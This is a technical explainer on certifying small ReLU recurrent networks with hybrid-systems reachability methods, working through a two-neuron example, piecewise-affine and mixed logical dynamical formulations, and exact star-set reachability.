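# Certifying small ReLU recurrent networks with reachability tools from hybrid-systems verification

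## What is a ReLU recurrent network, and what does it mean to certify one?

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Engineers use such networks where the right output depends on what came earlier, as in speech recognition or the control of a machine. Formal verification means proving statements about how a system will behave. One branch of it, hybrid-systems verification, was developed for systems that follow a simple rule for a while and then switch to another, such as a heater with a thermostat. A recurrent network of ReLU neurons switches between simple rules in a similar way, so the same tools can be used on it. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues knew of no earlier method for formally verifying systems built on recurrent networks when they published *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*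 in 2019.

### The equations

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A recurrent network with hidden size $d$ keeps $d$ numbers in memory, one per hidden neuron. Together they make up the hidden state $h_t$, which usually starts at zero. At each step the network combines this memory with the current input $x_t$:

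$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + U x_t + b)$$

The matrix $W$ sets how much each old memory value contributes to each new one, $U$ does the same for the input, and the vector $b$ adds constants, known as biases. ReLU acts on each of the $d$ entries separately. After $T$ steps, where $T$ is the sequence length, a readout turns the final memory into an output:

$$y = V h_T + c$$

When the network selects one of several answers, each entry of $y$ is the score of one answer, and the network selects the answer with the highest score. Some networks have a readout at every step, or a few ordinary layers after the memory, but the update rule is the same.

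A neuron's pre-activation is its value before ReLU is applied. If the pre-activation is positive, the ReLU is on and outputs it unchanged; otherwise the ReLU is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. If the pattern is fixed for a whole run, each step is an affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and so is the whole run. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and the network computes one affine function on each region.

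*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the input's length determines how many times the loop in the update rule runs. For a sequence of length $T$, we can therefore replace the loop with $T$ copies of the layer, each passing its hidden state to the next. This is called unrolling, and it produces a feedforward network, meaning one without loops. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every sequence of length $T$. They offer two constructions. One multiplies all the inputs by $U$ at the start and stores the results until they are needed, while the other carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each by $U$ at its own step.

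Unrolling a recurrent network over $T$ time steps makes every tool for feedforward networks available, but it also makes the network larger. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) state that unrolling adds $(T-1)\cdot d$ neurons to a network with $d$ memory units, and they note that $T$ can run into the hundreds in real applications.

### A network with two hidden neurons

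The following network is small enough to run by hand. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and reports the position of the smaller one. Here $d = 2$ and $T = 2$, there are no biases, and the weights are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} +1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & +1 \\ +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

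Feed it 3 and then 1:

| Step | Input | Memory before | Pre-activations | Memory after | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | on, off |
| 2 | 1 | (3, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | off, on |

The readout multiplies the final memory (0, 2) by $V$ and gives the scores (−2, 2). The second score is higher, so the answer is "the second input", which is right, since 1 is less than 3.

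### Proof and testing

That run was a test, and it settled the matter for one pair of numbers. A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For this network a certificate takes only a few lines. After the first step the memory is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0))$, and whatever the sign of $x_0$, the first entry minus the second equals $x_0$. The pre-activations at the second step are therefore $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. The readout subtracts one ReLU from the other, and by the same identity the scores come out as

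$$y = (x_1 - x_0,\; x_0 - x_1).$$

The first score is higher exactly when $x_0$ is the smaller input. This covers every pair of real numbers except ties, where both scores are zero and neither input is smaller.

Few networks allow a proof this short, and the tools need the property in a standard form. *Fast and Complete* (2020) reduces the task to proving or disproving that $f(x) \ge 0$ for all $x$ in a set $C$, where $f$ is a single number that the network computes. Most properties fit this form because the last layer can include a comparison between outputs. In the example, let $C$ be the pairs with $x_0 \ge x_1$ and let $f$ be the second score minus the first. Subtracting the first row of $V$ from the second gives the single row (−2, +2), and the input (3, 1) gives $f = 4$. A solver typically searches $C$ for an input with $f < 0$ and either finds such a counterexample or proves that none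 exists.

A network can do very well on tests and still be wrong. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small feedforward networks. The first computes the maximum of two numbers exactly. The second has the same shape but different weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). If these outputs are rounded to whole numbers, the second network passes all three tests, but for (0, 1000) it returns about 997.3. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) had already objected that checks relying on test datasets are incomplete.

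Random testing does support a statistical claim. If 10,000 independent random inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 for inputs from the same distribution. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this kind of claim is the better one to seek for agents with recurrent memory. Their method samples the memory states that an agent's own behaviour produces and estimates what share of them leads to a bad action, with a stated error and confidence. They object that the usual verification tools give only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", which doesn't show how often violations occur, and that an analysis that includes too many memory states will report violations from states that no real history could produce. Both objections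 are fair, but a sampling estimate cannot exclude a rare failure, and an adversary who picks the input may be able to trigger one.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound. It is harder to keep soundness and still give a definite answer in most cases.

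*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents an exact algorithm and an approximate one. The exact algorithm is sound and complete, but slow. The approximate algorithm replaces the set of possible memory states with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains nothing bad, the property holds. If it does contain something bad, the enlargement may have introduced it, so the algorithm returns "unknown". Recurrence makes this problem worse because the error from one step feeds into the next. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) treats the accumulation of these errors over time as the central difficulty.

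A program can give wrong results even when the method it implements is sound in theory. Jacoby and colleagues applied their method, which is also sound in theory, to a small speaker-recognition network and reported it robust around all 25 test inputs for every length from 2 to 20 steps. When Tran and colleagues ran their exact algorithm on the same benchmark, they found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. The earlier tool still certified the network when Tran and colleagues allowed disturbances 100 times larger. Two sound methods cannot disagree in this way, so the error must be in the code of one of the tools or in how it formulated the problem. Counterexamples are easier to check than certificates because anyone can run the network on them.

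### Four kinds of property

The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose the two-neuron network receives the input (3, 1) and each number can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The gap between the two numbers starts at 2 and shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the answer cannot change for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, both numbers can reach 2 and tie. A robustness certificate covers only the inputs near one sequence. To assess a whole network, Tran and colleagues report the fraction of a collection of sequences for which the proof succeeds, so 20 successes out of 25 give a score of 0.8.

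A second kind of property is that the network produces no unsafe output within $T$ steps. Jacoby and colleagues use a toy network with a single memory neuron, which adds each input to its memory and applies ReLU. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If every input lies between −3 and 3, the output cannot reach 16 within five steps, because each step adds at most 3, for a total of at most 15. In control problems, the network's output also affects its next input. In an example from Akintunde and colleagues, a cart on a track of length 100 must be at most 10 from the start after five steps.

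Robustness and avoidance are essentially the same question. As *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) explains, the small changes around an input form a box, the wrong answers form a region of the output space, and the question is whether the network maps any point of the box into that region. The reachable set is the set of all states or outputs that the network can produce from the given inputs. To answer the question, one computes this set, or a set that contains it, and checks whether it touches the bad region.

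Functional correctness is a stronger property, which requires the network to give the right answer throughout the stated set. The proof above that the two-neuron network always finds the smaller input is an example. Bollig lists computing a maximum and sorting a list as other properties that one can write as a formula. For most tasks no such formula exists. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. This explains much of the attention to robustness, which requires only that the answer stay the same. A network can therefore pass a robustness check around an input that it gets wrong.

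The most ambitious kind of property is a guarantee for sequences of every length. A certificate for one value of $T$ need not hold for another. In the exact results of Tran and colleagues, the network is robust around two inputs at 5 and 15 steps but not at 10 or 20. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the natural question is whether it will always remain in a safe region, which Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) ask in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Induction can sometimes prove a property for every length. In the toy network with one memory neuron, the output after $t$ steps never exceeds $3t$, because the bound holds at the first step and each further step adds at most 3.

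No method can always succeed at this. Hosseini and colleagues show that when linear constraints can describe the agent and its environment, an algorithm can in principle answer any question about their behavior within a time limit. Questions without a time limit are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Bollig proves that no algorithm can tell, for every recurrent network that classifies strings, whether the network accepts at least one string. Bournez and colleagues show that even for a ReLU block four neurons wide, applied repeatedly to its own output, it is undecidable whether the block can reach a given region when the number of steps is unlimited. With a limit of $T$ steps, and with difficulty measured against $T$ itself, the question is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

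### Why study networks this small?

Exact answers are feasible only for small networks. Each of the $d$ neurons can be on or off at each of the $T$ steps, which allows up to $2^{dT}$ activation patterns. The two-neuron example has at most 16. For a network with $d = 16$ and $T = 10$ the limit is about $10^{48}$, and although most of those patterns may never occur, an exact method still has to rule them out. Small networks are also useful in control engineering and interpretability. Control engineers use recurrent networks to model a machine, estimate quantities they cannot measure, and control the machine, and these jobs do not always need many neurons. In one example from *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), ten hidden neurons model a simple moving mass together with its controller. Interpretability research tries to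 explain how a trained network arrives at its answers. ARC offers its models, the largest of which has 1,408 parameters, as test cases for this research, because it thinks we probably won't fully understand language models with billions of parameters until models with a few hundred are easy to understand.

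## Why can such a network be treated as a hybrid system?

A hybrid system combines quantities that vary continuously with a mode that jumps between a finite number of values. Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 17 °C and 23 °C by switching a heater between two modes, "on" and "off". While the heater is on, the temperature $\theta$ follows the differential equation $\dot\theta = K(\rho - \theta)$, and while it is off, $\dot\theta = -K\theta$. The constant $K$ depends on the room and $\rho$ on the heater's power. In a ReLU recurrent network, the memory corresponds to the temperature and the activation pattern to the mode.

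### Each activation pattern is a mode

Multiplying the pre-activations by a suitable diagonal matrix of ones and zeros has the same effect as ReLU, so we can write the update rule as

$$h_{t+1} = D_t\,(W h_t + U x_t + b),$$

where the $i$-th diagonal entry of $D_t$ is 1 if the $i$-th pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed mask $D$, the step is an affine map with matrices $DW$ and $DU$ and constant $Db$. Each mask is therefore a mode.

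The guard of a mode is the condition under which the system uses it. Here every neuron that the mask keeps must have a pre-activation of at least zero, and every neuron that it removes must have one of at most zero. Since $2D - I$ has $+1$ on the diagonal for the first group and $-1$ for the second, the guard is

$$(2D - I)(W h + U x + b) \ge 0.$$

These are $d$ linear inequalities in the memory and the input, so the guard is a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Neighbouring guards share a face on which one neuron's pre-activation is zero. This overlap creates no ambiguity, because that neuron outputs zero in either mode.

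With $d$ entries that are each 0 or 1, there are up to $2^d$ modes: 4 for $d = 2$ and 65,536 for $d = 16$. How many can occur depends on the weights. If the rows of $W$ and $U$, placed side by side, are linearly independent, then some memory and input produce every combination of signs, although the network may never reach that memory. In the two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two inputs, the second pre-activation is always the negative of the first. Both neurons can never be on together, and both are off only when both pre-activations are zero. Two modes remain:

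| Mode | Guard | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | $x \ge h_1 - h_2$ | $(x - h_1 + h_2,\; 0)$ |
| off, on | $x \le h_1 - h_2$ | $(0,\; h_1 - h_2 - x)$ |

In the earlier run, the input 3 satisfies the first guard and the input 1 then satisfies the second. The table also shows why the proof was so short. Let $g = h_1 - h_2$. In both modes the new value of $g$ is $x - g$, and the readout uses only $g$, so the switching never affects the answer. A verifier usually cannot rely on this and has to track the modes separately.

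There is a second way to write the same network. If we track the pre-activations $z_t = W h_t + U x_t + b$ instead of the memory, the rule becomes

$$z_{t+1} = W D_t z_t + U x_{t+1} + b.$$

Now the signs of the state alone determine the mode, and the input is added as a separate term. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (2019) uses a similar form for recurrent networks and counts $2^d$ regions separated by $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ borders, or 524,288 borders for $d = 16$. On each border, one neuron is at zero and the other $d - 1$ have fixed signs.

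### Three descriptions of a switching system

Control engineers have several standard formats for such systems, and each comes with its own methods. The closest to the mask form is the piecewise-affine (PWA) system. Heemels, De Schutter and Bemporad (2001), in *Equivalence of hybrid dynamical models*, define it by a list of convex polyhedra $\Omega_i$ with one affine rule for each. In the notation used here,

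$$h_{t+1} = A_i h_t + B_i x_t + f_i \quad \text{whenever } (h_t, x_t) \in \Omega_i.$$

The network is exactly a PWA system with $A_i = D_i W$, $B_i = D_i U$, $f_i = D_i b$, and the guards as its polyhedra.

A hybrid automaton is more general. In Jiang's definition, it has a finite set of locations (the modes) and a set of real-valued variables. Each location has flows that describe how the variables evolve over time and a condition that must hold while the system stays there. Edges connect the locations and specify when a jump may happen and how it changes the variables. An execution alternates between letting time pass within a location and jumping instantly along an edge. A ReLU network needs only the jumps. It can be modeled with one location and up to $2^d$ edges that lead back to it, each with the guard and affine map of one mask.

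The third format replaces the list of regions with binary variables. *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints* (Bemporad and Morari, 1999) introduced mixed logical dynamical (MLD) systems, which consist of linear equations of motion and linear inequalities over real and integer variables. For a ReLU network, one binary variable per neuron records whether the neuron is on, and the inequalities force its output to equal the pre-activation if it is on and zero if it is off. The description needs $d$ binary variables per step instead of a list of $2^d$ regions.

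Heemels and colleagues illustrate the formats with a system that contains a single ReLU. Its state $s$ and input $u$ obey $s_{t+1} = 0.8 s_t + u_t$ when $s_t \ge 0$ and $s_{t+1} = -0.8 s_t + u_t$ otherwise. One formula covers both cases:

$$s_{t+1} = -0.8\,s_t + 1.6\max(0, s_t) + u_t.$$

For $s_t = 5$ this gives $-4 + 8 = 4$ plus the input, and for $s_t = -5$ it gives $4 + 0$ plus the input, as the two rules require. The paper defines max-min-plus-scaling systems as those whose formulas are built from maxima, minima, sums and multiples. A ReLU recurrent network belongs to this class without being reformulated.

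### When the descriptions are equivalent

Bemporad and Morari proved that piecewise-linear systems, which are PWA systems without the constant terms, can be written in MLD form. In *Observability and Controllability of Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Bemporad, Ferrari-Trecate and Morari extended the result to PWA systems and proved the converse. Heemels and colleagues then showed how to translate between five classes of system, so an engineer can work in the most convenient one and use results from the others. Some of the translations require conditions, which a ReLU network meets with one reservation.

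Converting a PWA system to MLD form requires the system to be well-posed, meaning that the current state and input uniquely determine the next state and the output. A network satisfies this because it computes a function. The states and inputs must also stay within known bounds. If the inputs lie in a box and $T$ is fixed, we can calculate bounds on the memory step by step. For an unlimited run, there may be no bound. If the toy network that adds each input to its memory keeps receiving the input 3, its memory will eventually exceed any bound, so an MLD model of it is valid only up to a chosen number of steps.

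The bounds also limit which inputs a proof covers. For the two-neuron network, however, a proof for inputs between −1 and 1 extends to every pair of real numbers, because the network has no biases and doubling both inputs therefore doubles both scores. Networks with biases do not generally scale this way.

MLD models also cannot express strict inequalities, so a condition such as $s < 0$ has to become $s \le -\varepsilon$ for some tiny $\varepsilon$. This makes the translation slightly inexact for a system that jumps at the boundary between two regions. A ReLU network is continuous, and Heemels and colleagues note that for continuous PWA systems we can set $\varepsilon = 0$ and the translation stays exact.

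Translating from MLD back to PWA requires that the state and input also determine the auxiliary variables, a property that Heemels and colleagues call complete well-posedness. Their one-ReLU example lacks this property when $\varepsilon = 0$, because the binary variable can be 0 or 1 at $s = 0$. This matters little for a network, since both choices give the same next memory and a verifier that starts from the weights already has the PWA form.

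Equivalent descriptions can differ in size. Heemels and colleagues need one pair of linked variables to express their example in another of the five formats, while the translation in their proof would produce nine pairs. The gap can be far larger for a network. *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2024) uses one two-valued variable per region to describe a PWA system, and one per term of each maximum to describe the neural network that controls it. For a memory of 16 neurons, the first encoding would need 65,536 variables per step. The second would need 32, because ReLU is a maximum of two terms.

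### What the translation brings

The most direct benefit is a way to compute reachable sets. A verifier cuts the set of possible memories and inputs along the guards, applies each mode's affine map to its own piece, and collects the results. If the starting set is a polyhedron, each piece remains one, so the computation can be exact. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, traces the tool's star sets to earlier work on large linear systems. A star set is a centre plus combinations of basis vectors whose coefficients obey linear constraints. Cutting it with a half-space or applying an affine map to it is easier than with an ordinary polyhedron. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists recurrent networks among the types that NNV handles with these sets.

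Control theory also has methods for finding sets that a system never leaves. Teichrib and Schulze Darup compute such sets for PWA systems by mixed-integer linear programming, and in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (2025) they add bounded disturbances at each step. Their controllers are feedforward networks, but the pre-activation form of a recurrent network fits the same equation, with $W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_t) + b$ in place of the controlled system and $U x_{t+1}$ in place of the disturbance. If the network's pre-activations start in a set that the system never leaves under any allowed disturbance, they stay in it for all inputs within the stated bounds.

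Researchers who study the long-run behavior of recurrent networks use the modes to find fixed points, which are memories that a constant input leaves unchanged. The procedure in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) fixes a mask, solves the resulting linear equations, and checks that the solution lies in the region where that mask applies. For the two-neuron network with a constant input of 4, the "on, off" mode gives the candidate $(2, 0)$, which satisfies its guard because $4 \ge 2$. The "off, on" mode gives $(0, -2)$, which fails because its guard requires $4 \le 2$. A solution like this, outside its own region, is called a "virtual" fixed point. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most candidates are virtual and describes a heuristic that uses them to choose where to search next instead of trying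 all $2^d$ masks. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) uses the same piecewise structure to locate the sets of states that lead into a fixed point or away from it.

However, studying the modes one at a time is not enough. Bemporad, Ferrari-Trecate and Morari gave counterexamples in which the observability of a PWA system (whether the outputs reveal the state) and its controllability (whether the inputs can steer the state) do not follow easily from those of its linear parts. An auditor who checked each of a network's masks separately could likewise miss behavior that arises from the order in which the masks occur.

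### Where the fit is poor

An engineer can write down both of the thermostat's modes, but a recurrent network has exponentially many, and no one chose them individually. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) report in *Verisig* that tools for linear hybrid systems scale to a few thousand state variables, so a memory of 16 numbers is small by comparison. The difficulty is the number of modes. Teichrib and Schulze Darup reject methods that need every affine piece of a network, because computing the pieces is intractable even for small networks.

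A trained network may use only a few of its modes. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) builds a graph of the activation patterns that a network visits and the transitions between them, then merges regions by replacing some ReLUs with linear functions. In its example, a network with four ReLUs visits 7 of the 16 possible patterns, and making two of the ReLUs linear reduces the number to 3. This method helps explain a network, but a certificate must still rule out or cover the patterns that no simulation visited.

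The inputs add a further difficulty. The thermostat's next mode depends on its temperature, but the network's also depends on an input that may take any value in the allowed set. From the memory $(0, 0)$, the two-neuron network enters one mode if the first input is positive and the other if it is negative. Each step adds uncertainty, so the set of possible memories can branch even when the starting memory is known exactly. Tracking this set is enough to prove robustness around a given input sequence, but proving that the network returns the position of the smallest input also requires tracking the earlier inputs, because the right answer depends on them. With 16 neurons and ten single-number inputs, the tracked set then has 26 dimensions instead of 16.

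Many hybrid-systems tools are also designed mainly to handle continuous flow, which a ReLU network does not have. Under the usual smoothness conditions, a differential equation on the same $d$ variables cannot reproduce a step in which a neuron is off for a range of memories. Such an equation never merges two states, because running it backwards recovers each of them, but an off ReLU merges many states, since it turns both −1 and −5 into 0.

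Some variants avoid this obstacle. The network in *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* adds a multiple of each neuron's old value outside the mask, so a step need not erase an off neuron's value. *Transformation of ReLU-based recurrent neural networks from discrete-time to continuous-time* (2020) converts ReLU networks into continuous-time systems. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* defines its model directly in continuous time, with a linear differential equation in each region that one can solve exactly. These models are closer to the systems that hybrid-systems tools are designed for, but their number of regions can still grow exponentially with $d$.

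### General tools on recurrent networks

No one appears to have published a case of running an unmodified general hybrid-systems tool on a discrete-time ReLU recurrent network. Zhang and Xu reviewed earlier reachability work on recurrent networks in 2026 and listed unrolling, invariant inference and star sets, but no general hybrid-systems tool.

The nearest test uses a continuous-time recurrent network that balances a pole on a cart. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) used it to compare their own tool, LRT-NG, with Flow\*, which handles nonlinear hybrid systems, and CAPD, a library for rigorous calculations with differential equations. All three compute a tube that contains every possible trajectory. The combined system has 12 dimensions, and each starting value can vary by only 0.0001. The tube from Flow\* blew up before time 0.29 and the one from CAPD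 before 0.33, while LRT-NG reached 0.57. Dimension alone does not explain the failures, since Flow\* and CAPD both followed a 17-dimensional quadcopter model to time 2. These poor results concern smooth equations and do not show how a tool would handle ReLU switching.

Verisig takes the opposite route from the mask form: it turns the activation function into a differential equation. It applies to networks that use the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its own value, since $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$. For a neuron with pre-activation $x$, Ivanov and colleagues define $g(\tau) = \sigma(\tau x)$, where $\tau$ is an artificial time. This function starts at $g(0) = 0.5$ and follows

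$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = x\,g\,(1 - g),$$

so at $\tau = 1$ it equals $\sigma(x)$, the neuron's output. Each hidden layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time. The jump to the next mode computes the new pre-activations from the old outputs and resets every $g$ to 0.5. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes a hybrid automaton with $L + 1$ modes and $2N$ main variables, plus a clock and an output.

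In Verisig, the number of modes grows only with the number of layers because a sigmoid never switches. The same method fails for ReLU because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tau x)$ grows at the constant rate $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and computing that rate requires already knowing whether the neuron is on. Verisig needs few modes, but its equations are nonlinear, and Flow\* can only overapproximate their reachable sets. The theory is also less settled. Ivanov and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide reachability for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the numbers involved. For deeper networks, their proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about exponentials.

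Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They split the range of starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals, some only 0.005 wide, because wide intervals caused large approximation errors. For 12 of the intervals, they used Flow\* to prove that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 gave a score of 88, so the property is false on that interval.

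Ivanov and colleagues say that the technique also applies to recurrent networks, but their case studies use feedforward controllers. The extension is simple for a sigmoid memory, with one mode that repeats at every step and a jump that brings in each new input. In their scaling tests, Verisig's running time grew linearly with the number of layers. A mixed-integer method was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. An unrolled recurrent network gains a layer at every time step, so linear growth would be valuable if the approximation errors stayed small over the whole sequence.

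## How does exact polyhedral reachability follow every possible hidden state?

An exact reachability tool runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once. After each step, it holds a list of polyhedra that together contain every hidden state the network could be in, and no others. Tran and colleagues developed the version described here, which works on the recurrent network without unrolling it.

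### One step of the algorithm

Let $H_t$ be the set of possible memories after $t$ steps and $X_t$ the set of inputs allowed next. The update rule for a single memory carries over to sets:

$$H_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W H_t + b) \oplus U X_t\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. For example, $[0, 1] \oplus [-3, 3] = [-3, 4]$.

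The verifier applies $W$ and $b$ to each polyhedron in the list and adds $U X_t$, which gives every possible vector of pre-activations. It then applies ReLU one neuron at a time, an operation Tran and colleagues call stepReLU. For each neuron, it finds the lowest and highest pre-activation in the polyhedron. If the lowest is at least zero, the neuron is on throughout and its coordinate stays the same. If the highest is at most zero, the neuron is off throughout and its coordinate becomes zero. If zero lies strictly between them, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier cuts the polyhedron in two where the pre-activation is zero. It leaves the "on" piece unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero in the "off" piece. Once it has done this for all $d$ neurons, each piece belongs to a single mode.

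After the last step, the verifier passes the pieces through the readout in the same way and checks whether any of them touches the bad region. No operation adds unreachable points to the set, so any point in the bad region is an output the network produces for some allowed input, and the method is complete as well as sound.

The Minkowski sum pairs every possible hidden state with every possible input. This is correct when an adversary can change each input separately, but in a control loop the network's output affects its next input, so many of these pairs can never occur. Zhang and Xu handle such loops by tracking pairs of states that come from the same starting state.

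### Three ways to store a polyhedron

The amount of computation each operation takes depends on how the verifier stores the polyhedron. One option is a list of inequalities, $Az \le g$, with one row per face. Cutting the polyhedron then only requires adding a row, but applying an affine map $z \mapsto Mz + m$ is harder. If the map is invertible, the new inequalities are $AM^{-1}y \le g + AM^{-1}m$. However, a step in which any neuron is off sets a coordinate to zero, so its map is not invertible, and the verifier has to project the polyhedron by eliminating variables from the inequalities. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, one standard method, removes a variable by combining every lower bound on it with every upper bound, so ten of each can become 100 inequalities.

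The verifier can instead store the polyhedron as a list of vertices. Applying an affine map is then easy, because the verifier maps each vertex. Cutting is harder, because the verifier has to find the new vertices where edges cross the cut. The list can also be very long. If each input consists of 40 numbers and each number can vary within an interval, the input set is a box with 80 faces and $2^{40}$ vertices, about a trillion.

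A star set avoids both problems. It has the form

$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le g\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are the basis vectors, and the inequalities restrict only the coefficients $\alpha$. An affine map changes the centre and the basis vectors and leaves the inequalities alone. A cut does the opposite: the condition $a^\top z \le r$ becomes one more inequality on the coefficients, $\sum_i (a^\top v_i)\,\alpha_i \le r - a^\top c$.

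| Operation | Inequalities | Vertices | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Easy if invertible, otherwise projection | Map each vertex | Map the centre and basis vectors |
| Cut with a half-space | Add a row | Find the new corners | Add a row |
| Minkowski sum | Projection | Add all pairs of vertices and discard the interior ones | Add the centres and join the two lists of basis vectors and constraints |
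| Range of one coordinate | Linear program | Read it from the list | Linear program |

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets to analyze feedforward networks exactly in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *NNV* describes the resulting algorithm as similar to the older polyhedron method but much faster.

With star sets, the one slow operation left is finding the range of a neuron. An exact range takes two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Tran and colleagues therefore start with a quick estimate that uses only the lower and upper bounds of each coefficient. If the estimate shows that the neuron is always on or always off, the verifier can skip the linear programs.

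### The two-neuron network in full

The network that finds the smaller of two numbers needs only a few of these operations. It is enough to let each input range from −1 to 1, because the network has no biases and a proof for this box therefore extends to all pairs of real numbers. For networks with biases, Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) use star-based analysis to handle unbounded input sets in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*.

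At the first step, the memory is zero and the input is $x_0 = \alpha_1$ with $-1 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$. Multiplying by $U$ gives the pre-activations $(\alpha_1, -\alpha_1)$, a star with centre $(0, 0)$ and the single basis vector $(1, -1)$. The first pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the verifier splits the star by whether the first neuron is on or off. In the on piece, where $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, the second pre-activation ranges from −1 to 0, so the second neuron is off. In the off piece, where $\alpha_1 \le 0$, it ranges from 0 to 1, so the second neuron is on. The second neuron therefore needs no split of its own, and the step ends with two pieces, with memory $(x_0, 0)$ for $x_0 \ge 0$ and $(0, -x_0)$ for $x_0 \le 0$.

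For the second neuron, the quick estimate ignores the new constraint $\alpha_1 \ge 0$ and still gives a range from −1 to 1, so the verifier needs a linear program to show that no further split is necessary.

At the second step, $W$ sends both $(x_0, 0)$ and $(0, -x_0)$ to $(-x_0, x_0)$. Adding $U x_1 = (x_1, -x_1)$ gives the pre-activations $(x_1 - x_0,\; x_0 - x_1)$ in both pieces. Each piece contains inputs with $x_1 > x_0$ and inputs with $x_1 < x_0$, so the verifier splits each one along the line $x_1 = x_0$. As before, the first neuron's sign determines the second's. Four pieces result:

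| Inputs | Pattern at step 1 | Pattern at step 2 | Final memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 \ge 0,\; x_1 \ge x_0$ | on, off | on, off | $(x_1 - x_0,\; 0)$ |
| $x_0 \ge 0,\; x_1 \le x_0$ | on, off | off, on | $(0,\; x_0 - x_1)$ |
| $x_0 \le 0,\; x_1 \ge x_0$ | off, on | on, off | $(x_1 - x_0,\; 0)$ |
| $x_0 \le 0,\; x_1 \le x_0$ | off, on | off, on | $(0,\; x_0 - x_1)$ |

The readout $V$ maps a memory $(a, 0)$ to the scores $(a, -a)$ and a memory $(0, b)$ to $(-b, b)$. In all four pieces the scores are $(x_1 - x_0,\; x_0 - x_1)$. The first score minus the second is $2(x_1 - x_0)$, which is positive when $x_0$ is the smaller input and negative when $x_1$ is, so the network is correct on every input without a tie.

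Only 4 of the 16 conceivable patterns have a region of their own, because the network uses only two modes at each step. The earlier algebraic proof reached the same conclusion faster, but it relied on someone noticing an identity, which the splitting procedure doesn't require.

A proof of correctness has to track the earlier inputs as well as the memory. Star sets already do this, because the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the inputs and link each answer to the inputs that produced it. Tran and colleagues use this link to find counterexamples. When an output star touches the bad region, its constraints describe exactly the input sequences that lead there.

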